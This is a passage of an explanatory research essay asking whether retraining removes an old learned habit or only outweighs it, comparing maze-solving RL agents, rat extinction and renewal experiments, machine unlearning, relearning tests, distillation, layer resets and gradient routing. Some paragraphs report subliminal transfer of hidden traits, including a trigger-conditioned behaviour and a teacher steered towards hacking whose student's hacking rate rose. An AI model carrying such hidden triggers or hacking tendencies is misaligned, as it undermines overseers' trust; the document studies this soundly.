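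Their test for copying is better than an ordinary success rate. They showed the network four images of each of two characters, randomly labelled the characters 0 and 1, and considered only its choice between 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help with that choice, so even a weak tendency to copy should raise accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

The decline in this test is good evidence that copying had stopped influencing the answers. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether the networks could quickly relearn to copy, or whether parts of the old mechanism remained. Their networks also trained on the same kind of data throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a strategy can form and fade within a single run, but not that retraining would remove an established one.

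The researchers suspect that the two strategies compete for space. In wider networks, which can carry more information from layer to layer, copying reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Extra width didn't consistently help networks trained on copying alone, so it probably helped by reducing competition. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped copying last, apparently because copying needs smaller weights than memorising does. Weight decay can therefore preserve the older of two strategies as well as remove it.

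Singh and colleagues also had a guess about why memorising wins in the end. To copy a label, a transformer has to find the matching images through attention, which gives some weight to every image. Copying would therefore always be slightly imprecise, and training would slowly come to favour memorising. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a result that fits this idea. When the researchers matched the labelled images to the image the network had to label, training no longer favoured the rival strategy in the long run, and copying persisted. Whether copying lasted therefore seems to have depended on a small disadvantage that hardly affected accuracy.

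In the two-weight model, weight a can grow without taking anything from weight b, so the two don't compete for space. In a real network, the mechanism for finding cheese might eventually take over parts that the corner habit had used, even if the habit did little harm. If so, a network with spare capacity would be more likely to keep an old habit than a small network that needs the space.

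## What happens to an animal's old habit when it stops paying?

Psychologists have studied how animals lose learned responses since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs in the early 20th century. Their experiments are useful here because the animal learns the habit before it is trained against it, and none of the maze networks were trained in that order. Neuroscientists can also switch off part of an animal's brain for a few seconds and see which habit takes over.

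Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the reward that used to follow it stops. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming. The response can return even while it still produces no reward, which suggests that extinction doesn't undo the original learning. This can happen in at least three ways. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the surroundings where extinction took place. In spontaneous recovery, which Pavlov described, it returns after some time. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal gets a few rewards without having to respond.

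### Pressing the lever in another chamber

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, studied renewal with two kinds of chamber in separate rooms. One kind had striped walls and smelled of pine cleaner, while the other was plain and smelled of lemon. In five daily half-hour sessions, 32 rats learned to press a lever in one kind (chamber A) that delivered a food pellet about every 30 seconds. Half of the rats then had four sessions without food in chamber A, and the other half had them in the other kind (chamber B). Each rat then spent 10 minutes with the lever in each chamber, again without food.

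The rats that had gone through extinction in B pressed more than ten times as much once back in A. This isn't very surprising, because pressing had always been rewarded there. The rats that had both learned and stopped pressing in A are more informative, because they pressed 67.2% more in B than in A even though pressing had never been rewarded in B. In both groups, all 16 rats pressed more in the chamber where they had not gone through extinction.

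Bouton and colleagues take this as evidence that extinction teaches the animal something new, which holds back the response mainly in the place where extinction happened. In the maze score, the pull b would remain, and extinction would have added an opposing push that works only in certain surroundings.

More extinction didn't eliminate the difference between chambers. In a second experiment, some rats had 12 sessions without food instead of four. They pressed less in both chambers, but 14 of the 16 still pressed more in B than in A, compared with 13 of 16 after four sessions. In a third experiment, 16 rats learned to press in one chamber, went through extinction in another and were tested in a third. Fifteen of them pressed more in the third chamber than in the extinction chamber.

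*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes a test with a row of levers, in which only presses on the middle lever were rewarded. When the rats returned to the original surroundings after extinction, they briefly spread their presses over the levers in a pattern that resembled the old one. This suggests that a specific habit returned, because a change of surroundings that only made the rats more active might raise the number of presses without restoring the pattern. However, the rats had also pressed mostly near the middle during extinction, so the old pattern had never quite disappeared.

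Renewal is also less dependable than these results suggest. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports on 12 rats that learned to respond to a signal for a reward and then went through extinction in the same place. When tested in a new place, they responded less, whereas renewal would have made them respond more. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that several earlier lever-pressing experiments had also failed to produce renewal in this design.

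In extinction, no response is rewarded any more, whereas in decorrelating training the mouse could still get the reward by going somewhere else in the maze. Bouton and colleagues describe a closer parallel, called resurgence. Researchers stop rewarding one response and reward a second one instead, and the animal switches. When they stop rewarding the second response too, the first may come back. The new habit evidently suppressed the old one only while the new one was strong, much as the network with b = 3 went back to the corner when a fell by half.

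### Could extinction weaken the original learning?

An influential theory from 1972, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats extinction as unlearning. The model gives everything the animal notices a value V, which measures how strongly that thing predicts reward. On each trial, the V of everything present changes by

change in V = learning rate × (reward − total V)

Training with a reward of 1 raises the total V to 1, and extinction, with a reward of 0, brings it back to 0. If the lever and the chamber have the same learning rate, each has a V of 0.5 after training in chamber A. Extinction in A then lowers both to 0, which removes the habit.

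In chamber B, by contrast, extinction starts with the lever at 0.5 and B at 0, and both fall until they sum to zero, at 0.25 and −0.25. So even in this model, extinction removes only half of what the rat had learned about the lever, and B's negative value cancels the rest. The table compares the model's totals with what the rats did.

| Learned in, extinction in, tested in | Total V at test | Result |
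|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 0.75 | More than ten times as many presses as in B |
| A, B, C | 0.25 | 15 of 16 rats pressed more than in B |
| A, A, B | 0 | 67.2% more presses than in A |
| A, B, A, with extra time in A without the lever | 0.25 | No detectable weakening of renewal |

The third row may still fit the model, despite appearances, because the rats had received about 60 free pellets in each chamber before training, which could have given B some value of its own. The last row is harder to explain. For every extinction session in B, these rats also spent four half-hour periods in A with no lever and no food. In the model, this should bring A's value to zero and cut renewal to a third, yet all 16 rats still pressed more in A than in B. Bouton and colleagues caution that they tried only one way of weakening the link between the chamber and food.

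They also note that several experiments with signals for reward or shock found no negative value in the extinction chamber itself. They therefore favour the idea that the animal uses the chamber to tell which of two lessons applies. If so, extinction works more like a switch that disables the old habit in one place than a counterweight to it.

*Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, a review of research mainly on learned fear, takes the more moderate view that extinction creates a competing memory but probably also changes the old one. One reason it gives is that extinguished responses usually return only in part. That is weak evidence, because the new learning could partly carry over to other places and times and suppress the response there. A more direct reason is that extinction changes the connections between nerve cells in a way that resembles depotentiation,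 the reversal of an earlier strengthening. But a weakened connection can still push the animal towards the old response, so the training may have reduced the habit without removing it.

### Retraining just after a reminder

Some researchers have claimed that well-timed extinction can change a memory instead of covering it up. According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, until the brain stores it again. In 2009, Monfils and colleagues took rats that had learned to fear a signal, reminded them of it once, and started extinction while the memory was supposedly unstable. The fear stayed away for longer than after ordinary extinction. A year later, Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in humans and suggested that the procedure could erase fear responses.

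Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012) found that a reminder before extinction kept fear from returning in people who had learned to fear signals for unpleasant sounds. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two human experiments that used different kinds of signal, to check whether an earlier failure was due to pictures that people fear easily. In both experiments, the fear returned whether or not a reminder had come before extinction.

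*Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* cites ten papers in which the procedure worked in animals, seven in which it worked in humans, and four that report failures, two of which it also lists as successes. These counts show that the effect is hard to produce reliably, but they don't give a success rate, because researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

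The failures may have a pattern. *The computational nature of memory modification* proposes that an animal infers from what it observes whether it is still in the situation it learned about. The animal revises the old memory if extinction seems to belong to that situation, but forms a new memory and leaves the old one alone if extinction seems to belong to a new situation. Small differences in procedure could then decide the outcome. In one failure the paper tries to explain, mice that had received shocks in a chamber went back there 29 days later for a three-minute reminder, followed an hour later by extinction. The next day, they were as afraid of the chamber as mice that had gone through extinction without a reminder.

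Results with drugs given after a reminder have also been hard to repeat. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat their own laboratory's result with the drug propranolol, which is supposed to interfere with storing a fear memory again. In the original study, the drug worked when the reminder contained a single surprise. It didn't work in the repeat, but the researchers warn that the other groups' results make this hard to interpret.

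Even a reliable effect wouldn't show whether the memory was gone, because the researchers measured only whether fear returned. These studies also concern fear rather than actions an animal performs for reward, so they provide little evidence about whether a reminder would help remove a habit like running to the corner.

### Switching off part of a rat's brain

We can learn more from evidence inside the brain. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats in a plus-shaped maze, always starting them from the same arm and putting food in the same side arm. Goodman explains in *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) that a rat can solve this task by going to a particular place in the room or by making a particular turn. Starting the rat from the opposite arm shows which method it is using, because the same turn now leads to the other side arm.

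After a week of training, most rats went to the place where they had found food. After another week, most made the turn that had led them to it. Packard and McGaugh then injected an anaesthetic into part of the striatum, a deep brain structure important for habits. The rats trained for two weeks went to the place again, so they could still use their first strategy even though they had stopped using it. But they had never been trained against that strategy, since both led to the food throughout training.

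Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) came closer to testing what happens when a habit stops being useful, in *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation of medial prefrontal cortex*. Their rats ran through a T-shaped maze in which a tone signalled whether to turn towards chocolate or a sugary drink. After training the rats for a long time, the researchers made one of the rewards unpleasant by pairing it with nausea. Rats that still ran to that reward when the tone signalled it were acting out of habit, in the strict sense that the reward's value no longer guided them.

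The researchers had added a light-sensitive protein to nerve cells in the infralimbic cortex, a small part of the prefrontal cortex, so that they could silence the cells with a flash of light. They did this only during the runs, which took about three seconds each. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe the sequence:

1. With the region silenced, the rats made about half as many runs to the unpleasant reward when the tone sent them there. The change took three trials on average, and it lasted on later days without the light.
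2. Over the following weeks, the rats increasingly ran to the other side whatever the tone told them, although these wrong-way runs earned nothing. The runs became faster and the rats stopped hesitating at the junction, which suggests that a new habit had formed.
3. When the researchers silenced the region again, the wrong-way runs dropped sharply. The rats went back to the unpleasant reward when the tone sent them there, and drank it. This took two trials on average.

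So silencing the region the first time blocked the old habit, while silencing it later blocked the replacement habit and brought the old one back. The rats probably didn't relearn the old habit, because it returned so quickly and especially because they still found the reward unpleasant. They kept avoiding the reward in their home cages even with the region silenced.

This experiment is the best evidence in the section that retraining can leave a habit in place. The researchers first confirmed that the rats had the habit. The rats then spent weeks in a situation where following it led to something they disliked, and the old behaviour was still there at the end. The experiment doesn't establish whether the old habit was influencing the rats all along but was outweighed, or had no influence until the switch-off released it.

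The role of the infralimbic cortex is also unclear. It can't simply be where the brain stores habits, because silencing it brought one back. Smith told Yong (2012), in *Breaking habits with a flash of light*, that habits may be "stacked upon one another", with this region promoting the newest. Consistent with this, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status* reports that inactivating the region turned an action guided by its outcome into a habit in rats that had been through several stages of training, but had no effect in rats with only a little training. Balleine, a habit researcher who wasn't involved in the 2012 study, told Yong that it was hard to say why silencing the region works, because the region has no direct connection to other areas involved in forming habits.

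Recordings from the striatum also suggest that habits can leave dormant traces. As rats learned to run a maze, nerve cells there became most active at the beginning and end of each run. This pattern faded when the researchers took the rewards away and returned almost fully formed when the rewards came back. Smith and Graybiel leave open whether the brain had suppressed the pattern, moved it elsewhere, or kept it in a form too faint to detect.

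### Which of these effects could a maze network show?

Renewal could occur in a maze network, because the picture contains the surroundings as well as the cheese. If researchers retrained a corner-running network only in mazes with one background, it could learn to suppress the habit there and still run to the corner in other mazes. Similarly, some retrained image classifiers still follow an old cue when it reappears.

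Spontaneous recovery could not occur in the maze network, because the network has no memory. With the weights fixed, the same picture gives the same probabilities a minute or a year later. The nearest equivalent to the passage of time would be further training on something else, which changes the weights.

A free reward would have no effect on a maze network after training ends either, since reward isn't part of its input. It could matter only if training continued, or if the agent had a memory and could observe its rewards.

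Extinction may also work differently in a network than in an animal. A rat has reasons to stop pressing a lever that no longer brings a reward, such as the effort it takes. If all reward stopped in the maze, the mouse's runs to the corner would at first earn less than the network predicted, and the habit would weaken. Once the predicted reward had fallen to zero, the advantage in the policy gradient update would also be zero and the habit would stop weakening, perhaps with much of it still in place. Decorrelating training avoids this problem because reaching the cheese still earns a reward, so the mouse can learn that another route is better.

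The largest difference between brains and the maze network is in how they are built. Packard and McGaugh could bring back an old strategy because the two ways of solving their maze depend on partly separate brain systems. The hippocampus supports going to a place, and the outer part of the striatum supports making a turn. The maze network has one series of layers, and the same channels send the mouse up or right whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. But brains don't always keep competing habits in separate regions. Within the infralimbic cortex of rats, Suto et al. (2016) found two memory traces with opposite effects on the same learned action. Competing habits can therefore share a region and still be separable, but only by a method that picks out particular cells instead of silencing the whole region.

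## Which tests can tell removal from outweighing?

Researchers commonly look for an old habit in a retrained network by watching how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations, trying to read the old cue from its activations, switching parts of it off, steering it, or measuring how quickly it relearns the habit. Each test can mislead, so it helps to try them first on networks where the right answer is known.

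Kaleem (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of what it learned. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then compared two kinds of model that couldn't name the birth cities of 48 of those people. One kind had never learned those cities. The other had learned them and then gone through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so those layers kept whatever they held about the cities. The table shows how well three tests told the two kinds apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

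| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions, including reworded ones | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 |

Ordinary questions were almost useless, while the other two tests worked fairly well. But Kaleem's frozen layers guarantee only that the facts were still stored, and a habit counts as outweighed only if it still pushes the agent toward certain actions.

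### Unfamiliar mazes

If training has only outweighed the habit, a mouse that misses the cheese should end up in the old corner disproportionately often, and more so as the cheese gets harder to detect. There is no special reason to expect this if training has removed the habit.

Measuring how often the mouse takes the cheese path at two strengths of the cheese signal is enough to work out a and b in the score a·C − b. Suppose it takes that path 99.3% of the time at full signal and 73% of the time at half signal. Those rates correspond to scores of 5 and 1, and the only values that fit are a = 8 and b = 3. Researchers could weaken the signal by fading the colour of the cheese rather than moving the cheese to a part of the maze where the network has less experience.

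The weak point is C, because halving the colour may not halve the signal. If it cuts the signal to a fifth, a network with a = 5 and b = 0 also takes the cheese path 99.3% of the time at full colour and 73% at half colour. A network that detects pale cheese poorly would therefore give the same results as one with a corner habit. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found could give a rough check on how far the signal drops, although they aren't the network's only source of information about the cheese.

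Taking the cheese away avoids this problem but creates another. The maze networks never trained without cheese, so their training didn't determine what they should do there. The mouse also starts at the bottom left, so a network that had never had a corner habit might still head up and right because most of the maze is in that direction. The test therefore has to compare how often the retrained network goes to the corner with how often a network trained on varied cheese from the start does.

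A network trained against a habit could also show it less often than a network that never had it. In Kaleem's experiment, when the smaller model had never learned a person's birth city, it typically gave the correct city a probability of about 1 in 8,000. When it had learned the city and then gone through a standard unlearning method, the probability was below 1 in 100 trillion. A model with no knowledge of the person would not be expected to give the city such a low probability. Some of the drop was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people the models had never learned about, but they fell further for the people the models were trained to forget.

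In the maze, unusually strong avoidance of the old corner would similarly suggest that training had added a push away from it. A lack of avoidance would show less, because decorrelating training doesn't directly penalize going to the corner, whereas unlearning directly penalizes the forgotten answer.

### Reading the corner from the activations

A linear probe could test whether the network's activations contain the next step towards the old corner. This is better than probing for the corner's position, which never changes if all the mazes are the same size. The probe should be tested on mazes that weren't used to train it, since it could otherwise succeed by memorising them. Kaleem took the same precaution by testing each probe only on people who weren't in its training data.

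If training only outweighed the habit, the probe should succeed somewhere in the network, because a pull towards the corner depends on some information about how to get there. The probe might also succeed if training removed the habit, because a mouse that can find cheese anywhere may work out the route to the corner without being drawn to it.

A failed probe is more informative, but it can also mislead. Two of the unlearning methods that Kaleem tested brought probe accuracy in the larger model down to 10–17%, compared with 10% for a model that had never learned the facts. Yet after either method, the larger model relearned the facts faster than the other model learned them for the first time. Whatever helped it relearn was in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect.

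*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports on a model edited to stop it producing a secret piece of text. After the edit, a probe still detected the secret perfectly, and one step of training on the secret brought it back. Both results indicate that the edit didn't remove the secret, but neither shows that the stored secret was still influencing what the model wrote.

To find out whether the corner information matters, researchers have to change it and see if the mouse moves differently.

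### Switching parts off

If the habit has only been outweighed, switching off the mechanism behind it should help the mouse reach the cheese in mazes where it would otherwise fail, without making it worse at getting around. If the habit is gone, no part of the network should have this effect when switched off.

Failing to find such a part is weak evidence of removal, because the pull may be spread over many channels. For example, in a network with a = 8 and b = 3, the mouse takes the cheese path 73% of the time when the cheese signal is at half strength. If 30 channels contribute equally to b, switching off five of them lowers b to 2.5 and raises the rate to 82%, a change that could be hard to notice in a small test. Switching off all 30 would raise it to 98%.

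A positive result needs checking too, because an ablation can help just by making the mouse go up less often, as may have happened with channel 121. Switching off a real corner mechanism should help in any maze where the wrong path leads to the corner, whichever direction that path goes, and should help more than switching off the same number of random channels. Setting a channel to zero can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches, so replacing the channel's values with those from another maze is usually safer.

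Researchers can also do the reverse and switch off whatever is holding the habit back. If the old behaviour returns, as it did in the rats, the habit was still there. Of these tests, only this one could reveal a pull that an opposing push exactly cancels. But if researchers switch off the cheese signal itself, the mouse behaves as if the maze had no cheese, and it may return to the corner only because that is its default.

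*Erase or Hide?* (2025) measures how unlearning changes the influences inside a language model for and against the forgotten answers. In most of the models tested, the influence against those answers grew much more than the influence for them shrank. Retraining the models on a small part of the forgotten material also brought back much of the rest. Similar measurements in a maze network would come closer to answering the question than a success rate does, because they distinguish a smaller b from a stronger opposing push.

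### Steering towards and away from the corner

Suppose a steering vector acts purely on the network's corner signal. Adding k copies of the vector changes the score to

score = a·C − b·(1 + k)

Each added copy changes the score by −b, so steering would measure the old pull directly. With a = 8, b = 3 and C = 0.5, the mouse takes the cheese path 73% of the time. Adding one copy lowers that to 12%, and subtracting one raises it to 98%. If b were zero, neither would make any difference.

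The 5×5 network doesn't fit this formula, because subtracting the top-right vector did nothing even though the network favours the corner. So a failed subtraction can't show that a network has stopped favouring the corner. A successful addition doesn't prove that a network has the habit either, since one without it might also respond to signs of a new path.

Turner found that too strong a vector ruins the mouse's behaviour, so a sensible test would try a range of strengths and compare the vector at each strength with a random vector of the same size.

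If researchers have a copy of the network from before retraining, they can compute the vector from that copy, where the habit is at full strength. However, retraining may change how the network represents the corner. The old vector could then stop working even though the habit survives, so they should also compute a new one from the retrained network.

### How quickly does the habit return?

Relearning tests can find traces that other tests miss. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a language model whose forgotten knowledge came back only after more training, and not with special prompts, examples or lower-precision weights.

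A network that has kept part of its old habit should relearn it faster than a network that never had it, but the two must be equally good at mazes. A network with random weights would have to learn to detect walls and follow corridors before it could run to any corner, so almost any trained network would learn the habit faster, even if it had never had the habit before.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, study the same problem in image classifiers. After an unlearning method makes a classifier forget one class, they adjust only its last layer, using artificial data, and measure how much of the class they can recover without harming the others. They then subtract the score of a similar classifier trained without that class. Several unlearning methods left the class easy to recover, but only some of them left it easier to recover than it was in the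 classifier that had never seen it.

The results of such comparisons can vary with the task. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. The unlearned models recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained one did on handwritten digits, but every unlearned model recovered more on faces.

Relearning also depends on the training material. In *BLUR* (2025), forgotten answers partly returned even after training on barely related text, and meaningless filler text helped slightly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that text with a similar structure restores forgotten material more effectively than text on the same topic. A maze network might likewise relearn faster simply because the new mazes resemble those from its first training.

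Putting the cheese back in the corner would be a poor relearning test for the maze, because a mouse that reliably goes to cheese would already succeed and have little to learn from. In the two-weight model, a network with a = 3.89 and b = 0 makes mistakes in only 2% of these mazes. Rewarding the same network for reaching the corner with no cheese in sight gives a 50% mistake rate at first, so the corner pull starts growing 25 times as fast.

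Even then, b has little effect on the speed of relearning. In the same model, reaching b = 3 without cheese takes only about 19% longer from b = 0 than from b = 1.2. Much faster relearning would more likely come from leftover machinery, such as a disconnected corner detector, which doesn't count as a surviving habit.

### A proposed maze experiment

A better test would start with networks that definitely have the habit and then train it away. The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published an experiment like it. It compares three groups of networks.

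| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Cheese always in one corner | Cheese anywhere |
| From scratch | None | Cheese anywhere |
| Retrained with few conflicts | Cheese always in one corner | Cheese usually in that corner, with a conflict share of 10% |

The closest existing work covers only parts of this. Brown and Young found lingering preferences, but in runs that didn't train against the first goal. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and other chance events. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used several seeds but trained every agent from scratch. Their corner task had a threshold of about 10%, so a much smaller conflict share might never get the third group to the same success rate as the others.

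All the mazes would be the same size, with the mouse starting at the bottom left. The old corner would be the top left for half of the networks with a first stage and the bottom right for the other half. These corners are mirror images from the mouse's starting point, so a general tendency to go up and right doesn't favour either. Researchers can therefore measure the habit by how much more strongly a network is drawn to its old corner than to the opposite one. The from-scratch networks have no old corner, so each would be given one of the two at random. Their average preference for it should be close to zero, which provides a check on the method.

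Even when the cheese can be placed anywhere, a corner can still be a slightly useful guide to it, because both tend to lie down the branch with more squares. Suppose one branch has three quarters of the squares ahead and the other has a quarter. If the cheese and the corner are each equally likely to be on any of those squares, they are in the same branch 62.5% of the time. The two-weight model would then settle at b = 0.26, with or without an old habit. This arrangement also cancels out that effect, because it compares two corners that are equally useful.

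The researchers would first confirm that each habit-trained network goes to its old corner in, say, 95% of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. They would save a copy of each network, begin the second stage, and test each network when it first takes the cheese path at 98% of decision squares. They would test it again after 20 times as much second-stage training, to see whether any remaining pull toward the old corner was still fading.

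Any pull that remains at 98% success may be small, such as the 0.37 that the two-weight model gives for a conflict share of 50%. With no cheese in the maze, a pull of that size would change an even choice between the two corners to 59% against 41%. Detecting a difference d between two groups with 80% probability takes roughly 16·(s/d)² networks per group, where s is the standard deviation across similar networks. For a difference of 0.37, that is about 19 networks per group if b has a standard deviation of 0.4 between seeds, or about five if it is 0.2. Testing each network in more mazes can't make up for having too few networks.

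Before using the other tests, the researchers should try them on a network with a habit that is known to be outweighed. They could make one by adding the outputs of a corner-running network to those of a cheese-seeking network, giving the cheese-seeking outputs more weight. The pull toward the corner would still be active but would usually be outweighed. A test that can't distinguish this combination from the cheese-seeking network alone shouldn't be trusted on the retrained networks. A test that can might still fail on them, because a habit in a retrained network may share channels with cheese-seeking.

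The saved copies would make the internal tests easier, because researchers could look for the corner mechanism while the habit is strong, then ablate and steer the same channels after retraining. To test relearning, they could copy each retrained network twice, then reward one copy for going to its old corner and the other for going to the opposite corner. Both copies would start with the same general maze skill, so faster learning of the old corner would have to come from something more specific.

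The researchers should decide what each result would mean before they see the data. These are the main possibilities.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The retrained networks prefer their old corner, even after much longer training | Training outweighed the habit |
| The preference is there at 98% success but disappears later | Removal was still under way when the networks first succeeded |
| No preference, but switching something off brings the habit back even with the cheese in view | An opposing push was cancelling the habit |
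| No preference and no active mechanism, but the old corner is faster to relearn | Training removed the habit but left useful parts of it |
| No preference, no active mechanism and no faster relearning | Training removed the habit, as far as these tests can tell |
| Only the networks with few conflicts prefer their old corner | The result depends on how often the old cue fails |

The last result would leave open whether the pull was left over from the first stage or stayed because the corner was still useful in the second. Training a fourth group from scratch with the same 10% conflict share could settle this, although the two-weight model predicts almost no difference between the two groups.

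Researchers could try the procedure on the existing 1×1 network, which already runs to the top-right corner wherever the cheese is. But starting with complete reliance on the corner may make the habit unusually easy to remove, as with the image classifiers that had relied entirely on the box. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a few varied mazes in the first stage, so that the networks learn something about cheese before the habit stops working.

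## Which training methods aim at removal?

Ordinary retraining strengthens whatever earns reward, so it can succeed without changing the old habit. Weight decay or a conflict share of 50% can make removal more likely, and regret-based training gives an agent more practice in mazes where the habit fails. More drastic methods discard some of the network's weights or control which parts of the network each example can change.

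### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can't take over a leftover mechanism directly, because it learns only from what the teacher puts out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this to remove abilities from language models. (They are a different group from the one that studied toxic text in GPT-2.)

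The researchers first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned a skill would remove that skill. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. Next they trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on texts in both languages, until the two hardly differed. They gave a third model, which started with random weights, the same imitation training. When they taught Korean to all three, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed as each other. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

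In practice there is no ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning:

1. They suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method, which needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data.
2. They trained a student with random weights to imitate the suppressed model on unlabelled text.

The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The result was weaker when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material, left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. The best alternative left its teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and the resulting student was harder to retrain.

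Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights instead of throwing them away:

new weights = (1 − α)·old weights + α·β·random noise

α controls how much the method damages the network. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the network is completely new. Distillation then repaired the damaged network, usually until it had regained 95% of the teacher's performance. A larger α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

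The results were more mixed for Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model with about 2 billion weights. With α = 0.25, it relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly but scored an average of 4.88% lower on a broad knowledge test. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired it too little, since the text they used equaled only 0.015% of its original training data in size.

These experiments test for removal by measuring how quickly a network relearns knowledge or skills, not habits of action. Igl and colleagues did copy game-playing agents into fresh networks, but they measured only performance, not relearning speed.

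### What a copy can inherit

A fresh student can still learn the habit from the teacher's outputs. In the two-weight model, a teacher with a = 8 and b = 3 at full signal takes the cheese path 99.3% of the time when the corner lies the other way and 99.998% of the time when it lies the same way. A student that reproduces both probabilities exactly must have a − b = 5 and a + b = 11, so it also has a = 8 and b = 3.

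The student would acquire most of this pull late. If the student starts from a = b = 0 and half of the mazes contain a conflict, b is only about 0.1 when the student solves 98% of conflicts. As the imitation becomes more exact, b then rises towards 3. The student would learn the habit much sooner from mazes with faint cheese, because the teacher often runs to the corner in them.

To copy only the corrected behaviour, the designers could therefore show the student the right move instead of the teacher's probabilities, and leave out runs where the mouse went to the corner and missed the cheese. They would also need conflicts in half of the mazes, because the student would otherwise learn a pull toward the corner from the mazes themselves.

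By contrast, training a student to copy the teacher's outputs should not pass on a corner pull that an opposing push exactly cancels, because the pull has no effect on those outputs.

A language model can also pass a trait to another model through training data that seem unrelated to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on this teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that the researchers had steered towards hacking raised the student's hacking rate from 10.9% to 58.3% of episodes.

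Starting the student from random weights should give some protection against this, because according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. A student that keeps most of its teacher's weights, as with a small α, may be more exposed, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Whether a student network inherits a habit from its teacher also depends on the kind of habit. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that knowledge of a benchmark passed to the student, but a refusal that depended on a rare trigger didn't. Its explanation is that a broad property changes the teacher's outputs in many places, while a habit with a rare trigger changes them only where the trigger appears. The French experiment shows that conditional habits can sometimes transfer too. A corner pull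 that operates in most mazes is closer to a broad property, so a student would be more likely to inherit it.

### Starting some layers again

Resetting takes less computation than other ways of discarding old weights. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed it in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) because agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. In one experiment, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times using only those points. Ordinary training on almost a million new data points didn't repair the damage.

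A second experiment showed that the problem was in the network, not the data. An agent updated nine times per step did badly, but a new agent that started with the failed agent's stored experience learned quickly.

The remedy is to reset some layers to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. The table shows the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. The Atari and robot scores are on different scales.

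| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The improvements are about 26% to 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Resets require no extra computation, but performance drops briefly after each one. Recovery depends on the stored experience, and emptying the store at each reset did serious harm.

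The method works on agents that act, but Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the agents performed better, not whether they had lost any early habits. The agents' early mistakes also weren't habits tied to a cue that had once predicted reward.

In the two-weight model, a full reset removes only what remains from earlier training. At a conflict share of 50%, this removes the small pull that a retrained network still has when it solves 98% of conflicts. At 10%, the reset achieves almost nothing, because the network learns to use the corner again.

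Resetting only the last layers would also leave any corner detector in the earlier ones intact. The new layers could quickly connect to it if it still helped the agent earn reward. If the stored experience is full of mazes with the cheese in the corner, training on it would teach the new layers the old habit.

### Confining the habit to a part that can be deleted

Researchers have struggled to find a separable corner mechanism in the trained maze network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoid this search by choosing during training where a network learns each behaviour. For every example, a mask determines which parts of the network the resulting update can change. The mask affects only learning, not how the network computes its output. After training, the designers delete the part that learned the unwanted behaviour.

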